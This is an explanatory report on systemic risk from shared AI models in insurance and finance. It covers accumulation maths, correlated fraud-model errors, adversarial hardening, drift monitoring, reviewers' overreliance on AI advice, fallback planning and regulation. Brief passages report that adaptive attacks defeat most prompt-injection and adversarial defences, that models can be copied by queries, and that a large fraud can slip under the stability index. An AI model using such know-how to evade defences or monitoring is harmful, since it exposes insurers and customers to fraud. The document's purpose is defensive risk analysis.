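The insurer can find out fairly easily that 30% of its customers use the supplier. It is much harder to find out what share of them cannot work without it, and the estimated loss varies twelvefold depending on that share. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum published by CyberCube in 2026, acknowledges that an outside scan of a company's systems can show that it uses Claude but cannot easily show what for. The paper suggests asking, among other things, whether AI supplements employees' work or replaces it.

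Insurers could also send customers a questionnaire, but Laux and colleagues warn that companies change their use of AI so quickly that even honest answers are likely to be wrong or incomplete. They expect insurers will eventually need to observe a customer's systems more often, with the customer's consent.

A more complete estimate exists for cloud computing. In 2018 Lloyd's of London and the modelling company AIR Worldwide estimated the losses if one of the three largest cloud providers in the United States failed for three to six days. Total losses would be $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion would be insured. Making the same estimate for an AI supplier would require similar information about how much revenue depends on its models.

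### How insurers' advisers changed their description

In a paper written after the CrowdStrike crash, Guy Carpenter called an AI vendor a single point of failure for all the customers using its models. But in 2025 its staff told a meeting of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance mathematicians, that AI had not reached that level. Actuarial Review reports that CyberCube and Cyence, which sell models of cyber catastrophes, agreed. They thought too few organisations used AI in the relevant way, or that AI affected too little of those organisations' revenue.

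These statements conflict less than they seem to. The earlier paper was about a supplier and its customers, while the 2025 discussion used CyberCube's definition, which covers only incidents that could disrupt a large number of companies. A vendor with 50 customers could fit the first description but not the second.

By 2026, CyberCube had changed its position. Laux and colleagues list AI as a single point of failure and say that thousands of organisations depend on a handful of foundation models. Their examples include an outage at Anthropic, a poisoned data source, a flawed version of a model that many companies use, and the withdrawal of a model, such as the Fable 5 suspension.

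AI use had clearly grown between the two assessments, and the Fable 5 suspension had shown that every customer could lose a model on the same day. The British figures on the largest model suppliers' shares also suggest greater concentration. But Laux and colleagues do not report how many companies would have to stop work or how much revenue they would lose, the two measures by which AI had seemed too small a risk in 2025. They also do not estimate the cost or probability of an AI outage. Their new description is reasonable given the growing risk, but they have not shown that AI has crossed a measured threshold.

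Both companies also have a commercial interest, because they can earn more if insurers believe AI requires specialist analysis. Guy Carpenter, now called Marsh Re, arranges reinsurance, and CyberCube sells insurers tools for estimating accumulations. Their caution in 2025 suggests that they do not exaggerate whenever it would help sales, but the 2026 assessment would be easier to rely on if it included figures that others could check.

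Guy Carpenter's staff also discussed whether the damage is reversible. Some researchers argue that cyber incidents cause smaller maximum losses than other disasters because technicians can restore a computer but can't undo an earthquake. This argument applies well to an AI outage but less well to wrong predictions, since an insurer that has paid thousands of forgers may never recover the money, even if the supplier repairs the model in an hour.

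### Why insurers avoid losses that arrive together

Insurance is cheaper when claims are independent, because total losses then vary less from year to year. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year. It expects to pay £10 million a year. If the losses are independent, they will exceed £19 million in only about one year in 200. British and European rules require insurers to be able to cover their losses in all but one year in 200, so this insurer needs about £10 million in premiums and another £9 million in reserves.

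If all 1,000 customers instead depend on one supplier, which fails once in 100 years, the expected cost is still £10 million a year. But the insurer needs £1 billion available, including £990 million in reserves. If investors want an 8% return on those reserves, the insurer must add about £79 million a year to its premiums, compared with less than £1 million if the losses were independent. The customers would pay roughly eight times as much to insure against the same average loss.

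An insurer that covers hurricanes in Florida can spread its risk by also covering earthquakes in Japan. This works less well for failures of a hosted AI model, because customers in both places may use the same one. A single failure can also lead to claims under several kinds of policy, since a faulty model could stop one company's business, cause another to give bad advice, and lead a third company's shareholders to sue its directors. Laux and colleagues warn that much existing insurance neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes these losses, so an insurer may have taken on the risk without charging for it.

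Cyber insurers had the same problem several years ago and responded by excluding some risks, explicitly covering others and writing new kinds of policy. Laux and colleagues expect them to do the same with AI. They also note that a business whose AI harms only itself may have no cover. This may be an important gap for companies that rely on predictions, and it could affect the insurer in the motor example if its model led it to pay a gang of forgers.

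In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and similar harm to other people, so the exclusions would not normally affect a cyber policy that covers an outage. The exclusions' definition of generative AI would also probably not include an ordinary fraud score. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applied to almost any use of AI. Such exclusions protect insurers from an accumulation of losses of unknown size by leaving those losses with their customers.

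In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that an executive at Aon, an insurance broker, thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used AI badly. He was more worried about a mistake by an AI supplier that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers that exclude AI may be doing so because they can't calculate how much money they would need after such a mistake, whether or not they think it is likely.

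An official stress test could provide some of the missing information. British regulators do not appear to have published results from any of the AI-specific tests that the Treasury Committee requested. The closest large exercise is probably the European Central Bank's 2024 test of how 109 banks would respond to a hypothetical cyberattack that damaged the databases of their main systems. The central bank asked 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery test. It concluded that banks had plans but needed to improve them.

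In that exercise, the banks were told that something had gone wrong. The organisers of a similar AI test could switch off a bank's fraud model for two days and count how many payments staff could check. Testing for an integrity failure would be harder, because the organisers would need to use a copy of the system that handled no real money, make its model slightly wrong without warning staff, and record how long it took anyone to notice.

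## How well the remedies work

An institution can add a second model, harden its existing one, check the model's inputs, ask people to review its output, or prepare to work without it. Experiments and calculations suggest that each measure stops some failures. The gains are often smaller than a buyer might expect, especially against an attacker who knows which measure is in place.

### Adding a second model

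Suppose an insurer pays a claim automatically only if two fraud models both accept it. Each model misses a share p of forgeries, and r is the correlation between their errors. The share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two models each miss 5% of forgeries and their errors are independent, 0.25% of forgeries get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, about 3.1% get past both (0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475). The second model then stops only 38% of the forgeries that the first missed, compared with 95% if the errors were independent. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for language models, since Hossain and colleagues measured an average of 0.56 among leading ones.

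A second model also delays honest customers. The table assumes 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are forged. Each model wrongly flags 10% of honest claims, and the models' errors are as correlated on honest claims as on forgeries.

| | One model | Two models, correlation 0.6 | Two independent models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgeries paid automatically | 50 | 31 | 2.5 |
| Honest claims sent to staff | 9,900 | 13,464 | 18,810 |

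With the second model, staff check about 188 more honest claims for each additional forgery they see. This ratio is the same whatever the correlation, because correlation reduces the extra work and the extra protection in the same proportion. If a forgery is worth £2,400 and staff recognise every one they see, the second model is worthwhile only if a check costs less than about £13, before counting the licence fee.

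The formula describes forgers who know nothing about the models. An attacker who can test forgeries on both models will look for one that both accept. Warren He and colleagues (2017) combined several weak defences for image models and found that an attacker who took the whole combination into account could still defeat it with small changes to the images. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences, including one that trained a group of models to make different mistakes.

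### Training models to fail separately

Cohen and colleagues studied whether several models can fail separately when only one set of training data is available. They measured the chance that all the models misjudge the same case. The results are mathematical, and the team did not test them on real data.

One method is to divide the data among several models. If a model trained on a random sample of 10,000 claims has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular forgery, three models trained on separate samples of that size all misjudge it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). This takes three times as much data, but dividing a fixed amount can also help. In the worst case, two models trained on separate halves fail together less often than one model trained on all the data fails. This guarantee holds only if a rule fits the data perfectly, which is unlikely with fraud records because some are mislabeled.

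Another method is to train repeatedly on the same data with different random choices, such as the model's starting values. Suppose one run misjudges a case with probability q. Suppose also that, with the random choices held fixed, two different samples lead to different answers with probability ρ. For most samples, the chance that k runs all misjudge the case is then at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

If q is 0.05 and ρ is 0.01, then for at least 90% of samples, three runs all fail together at most 0.8% of the time. But a ρ that low can require a very large amount of data, so Cohen and colleagues consider dividing the data more practical when an institution needs only a few models.

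Neither method can supply missing information. In the earlier example of a forgery found in one claim in 10,000, an insurer would need about 46,000 claims to have a 99% chance of including at least one such forgery, and about 69,000 to have a 99.9% chance.

A shared foundation model can also reduce the benefit of separate training data. Suppose half of foundation models would give an insurer's finished system a 38% chance of missing a forgery, and the other half a 2% chance. If three insurers each choose a model independently at random, all three miss the forgery 0.8% of the time. If they share one randomly chosen model, this rises to 2.7%, even if each trains the rest of its system on its own claims. An insurer may therefore gain more from collecting its own evidence, for example by inspecting a random sample of cars, than from buying a second brand of model.

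### Hardening a model

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. A program alters some training records until the model gets them wrong, then trains the model on them with the correct answers. Simonetto and colleagues tried this on five neural network designs. The table shows each design's accuracy on the credit data set used in the earlier attack.

| Design | Ordinary accuracy, standard training | Ordinary accuracy, adversarial training | Attacked accuracy, standard training | Attacked accuracy, adversarial training |
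| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 65.5% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 15.6% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Two designs became far more resistant without losing ordinary accuracy, but two others became useless. The scores seem to cover only applications that a lender should refuse, so a score of zero would mean that the hardened TabNet approved all of them. Ordinary testing would catch that failure before the lender used the model. The scores would not show whether a hardened model refuses more good borrowers.

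*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) found the same collapse in STG and TabNet. Several of its figures match the table exactly, so the two papers probably describe the same models and are not independent evidence. Hardening worked better for detecting phishing addresses. Simonetto and colleagues raised accuracy under attack for all five designs, from a range of 9–58% to 56–92%, without reducing ordinary accuracy.

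Details of the training can make a large difference. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gives an accuracy under attack of 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG on the same credit data, compared with 12.1% in the table. The training probably differed, for example in its use of artificial records. Simonetto and colleagues found that such records helped every design in at least one combination they tried.

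Defenders can also make a foundation model for tables more resistant to attack without changing its weights. They gradually replace the labelled examples the model uses to make predictions with attacked versions that have the correct labels. In one case this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, though the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

These tests mostly used the kind of attack the defenders had prepared for. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained credit models against one attack and tested them against others. The protection carried over well between attacks that use the model's gradient, but poorly to one that replaces values with extreme ones. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection without reducing ordinary accuracy. A lender that hardens its model against one published attack and tests it with the same attack will therefore overestimate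 the model's security.

Defences against prompt injection have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models, most of which had reportedly stopped almost all attacks in their original tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### Checking inputs, queries and files

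A camera can attach a digital signature to a photograph so that an insurer can check where it came from and whether anyone has edited it. The insurer could then detect that a claimant had added a crack to a signed picture of a van, but not that the claimant had photographed a staged scene or another picture. In 2025 Nikon withdrew the signing certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make the camera sign an image from another source. Many customers' phones don't sign pictures, so an insurer that insisted on signatures would turn away honest claimants.

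Query limits slow down anyone trying to copy a model. A decision tree that researchers copied with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes would take 58 days to copy at 20 queries a day. An attacker with 58 accounts could still copy it in one day, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to open.

Checking the signature on a model file takes little effort, but it does not help if the attacker controls the system that publishes the file. When attackers compromised Ultralytics in December 2024, the first two malicious releases came from the project's own automated system, so their publication records were genuine. The attackers published two later releases with a stolen key. These lacked publication records, so a strict check would have rejected them.

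Monitoring for drift means watching for changes in a model's inputs or scores. Lenders often use the population stability index. For each band of scores, they compare its current share of cases, a, with its past share, b, and add up

(a − b) × ln(a / b)

over all the bands. By convention, a total below 0.1 means little has changed, and one above 0.25 calls for an investigation.

This index can miss a large fraud. Suppose 90% of an insurer's 100,000 annual claims score below 30, and a gang adds 5,000 forgeries, worth £12 million, that also score below 30. The low band's share rises only to 90.5%, and the index is about 0.0003. Checking the sizes of claims would work better. If claims between £2,300 and £2,500 normally make up 2% of the total and all the forgeries fall in that range, its share rises to 6.7%. An index calculated from the claims inside and outside that range would still be only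 0.06, but an analyst would see that the range's share had more than tripled.

### Whether people catch wrong advice

Experiments with doctors show that even specialists often accept a model's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
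| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time. If an insurer's adjusters corrected 45% of a fraud model's misses, the share of forgeries it paid would fall from 5% to about 2.7%, only slightly better than adding a second model with a correlation of 0.6.

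Explaining an AI system's predictions may not help reviewers much. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly without AI, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Explanations that showed which part of an X-ray the model relied on did not significantly reduce this drop.

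Training in the use of AI does not seem to be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed such training diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice contained no planted errors. The trial was small, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

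Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured candidates of one race, participants chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. With unbiased recommendations or none, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. A planted bias could therefore get past many of the people an employer relies on to stop it.

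Reviewers at work may catch fewer mistakes than people in these experiments, because a good model is seldom wrong. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search pictures for a target. The participants missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained it, and 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. An adjuster who sees a hundred honest claims for every forgery faces a similar task.

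Review is also expensive if it covers every decision. At ten minutes each, 100,000 claims take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time employees.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. People accepted less wrong advice than when the system just showed an explanation, but they liked these designs less. An insurer can measure how many forgeries its reviewers miss by planting known ones among their cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Reviewers then also see forgeries more often.

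### Preparing to work without the model

An insurer can continue without its model only if it has people who can assess claims, records they can reach while the supplier's system is down, and a rule for which claims to handle first. Somebody must also have the authority to switch the model off, because staff who notice strange estimates may otherwise spend days looking for a manager willing to stop it.

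An insurer can prevent much of the backlog by paying small claims from long-standing customers at once. In the earlier example, the insurer received 900 claims a day and its adjusters could handle 150, so the queue grew by 750 a day. If half the claims are for less than £500 and come from long-standing customers, paying those immediately would cut the growth to 300 a day. Some of the payments would go to forgers, but the insurer could lose at most £225,000 a day on them. It would need to keep the rule confidential and limit each customer to one such payment, or a gang might cause an outage to exploit it.

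People expected to take over when an AI system fails may no longer have the skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. Differences between the patients may explain part of the fall, since the study did not assign them at random. Even so, insurance adjusters could lose their skills in the same way if they go months without estimating a repair themselves, and some companies will also have dismissed their adjusters.

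An insurer could keep those skills in use by having staff decide a random 5% of claims without seeing the model's score. At 900 claims a day, that is 45 claims, or full-time work for one and a half adjusters if each can handle 30 a day. Their decisions would also give the insurer an independent measure of the model's errors.

Using a replacement supplier also takes preparation. A score of 30 from a new fraud model may not mean the same as 30 from the old one, so the insurer has to run both models on the same past claims and choose a new threshold. The insurer also needs a contract, a working connection and enough reserved capacity to be served even if the supplier's other customers switch to it on the same day. The replacement should run on a different foundation model.

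Some technology companies already run their services on several clouds at once. The payment company Form3 does this to keep payments moving, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Like a standby server, this protects against an outage but not against wrong answers.

Whether these remedies are worth paying for depends on how often AI systems fail. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that companies should judge AI by its benefits minus the losses from its failures. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought some accidents were inevitable in complex systems with little slack, whatever their safety devices. On Jackson's view, a company that adopts AI later but recovers better from failures could overtake one that adopted it first. He supports the argument with hypothetical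 scenarios, so it is a reason to test fallbacks but not evidence that they work. He also cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had mature governance for autonomous agents.

### What the rules require

Few of the rules that apply to these systems deal directly with wrong predictions. The table shows the status of the main rules in late November 2026.

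| Rules | Who they cover | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and users of AI for listed purposes | Apply to these uses from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their technology suppliers | In force since January 2025 |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | In force since January 2025, with nine designations |
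| US insurance regulators' AI bulletin | Insurers in states that have adopted it | Guidance that more than 20 states have adopted |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses attacks on models more directly than the other rules do. It requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness. It sets no minimum accuracy for a model under attack, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about what is "appropriate".

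These duties apply only to uses on the Act's list. Annex III includes decisions about eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not include motor insurance, and its entry on credit exempts AI that detects financial fraud. The system that pays the driver's scraped-door claim would therefore probably fall outside Article 15. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

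Complying with the Act might have reduced the harm in the Dutch childcare affair. The Act requires developers to give users enough information to interpret a system's output, and requires users to have competent people oversee the system. These requirements would have addressed the unexplained risk scores that officials received, but not the strict repayment rules. A scheme like Robodebt would probably be exempt, because the Act does not aim to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

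DORA applies to banks, insurers (including motor insurers) and other financial firms in the EU. These firms must test their important systems, report major technology incidents, keep a register of supplier contracts and have exit plans for critical services. An insurer that had followed these rules would have been better prepared for an event like the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5, but the rules would not have prevented the withdrawal.

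EU authorities also oversee some suppliers directly. They had designated 19 by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The list includes large cloud providers but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

The British regime is similar. The Treasury designated the four cloud providers in July 2026 and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. None of the nine is mainly an AI developer. The Treasury Committee had wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. It welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical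 Third Parties Regime*.

Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* reports that the regime also encourages them to share information with their customers promptly. Early warning would help if a supplier discovered that its model had been giving wrong answers. But oversight covers only services that are systemic for finance, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). It may therefore not cover an AI model sold by a designated cloud company.

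The UK's designation of BlackRock comes closest to oversight of a shared predictive model. Reuters' *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg* reports that the designation covers the company's Aladdin platform, which many financial institutions use to manage investments and estimate their risks. If Aladdin stopped working, the regime's rules on testing and recovery would clearly apply. The rules are less suited to a case where the platform runs normally but its risk estimate is wrong for every customer.

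Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, so an insurer still needs its own fallback even when a supplier is designated. The regime would not have prevented the Cloudflare outage, because Cloudflare is not among the nine designated suppliers. Oversight also costs money, and regulators are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover that cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

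In the United States, the states regulate most insurance. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. States that adopt the bulletin expect insurers to have a written programme for managing AI, check outside suppliers of data and models, and seek contract terms that allow audits. A dispute like the one over nH Predict might be easier to settle if the insurer kept the records the bulletin describes, but the bulletin does not require an independent review of refusals that patients accept. The association has also been working on a framework for regulating the suppliers.

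Florida has reviewed outside models since the 1990s. A state commission of specialists checks hurricane models against published standards before insurers can use them to justify their prices. Having experts from outside the company examine a model's assumptions makes a hidden error less likely, but it does not guarantee a correct estimate. The commission accepted RMS's model both before and after its 2011 revision, although the two versions gave very different results for some portfolios.

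Rules can also make a shared weakness worse. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party points out that regulation is part of the system it is meant to protect. It gives the 2007–2008 financial crisis as an example of shared models failing together. Most of the mortgage industry valued its securities with much the same models, which the credit rating agencies had made standard. The working party recommends stress tests for a major flaw in a widely used model, and scenarios that insurers work out without their models. A regulator could run such tests without approving a particular model, which would leave insurers freer to use different ones.
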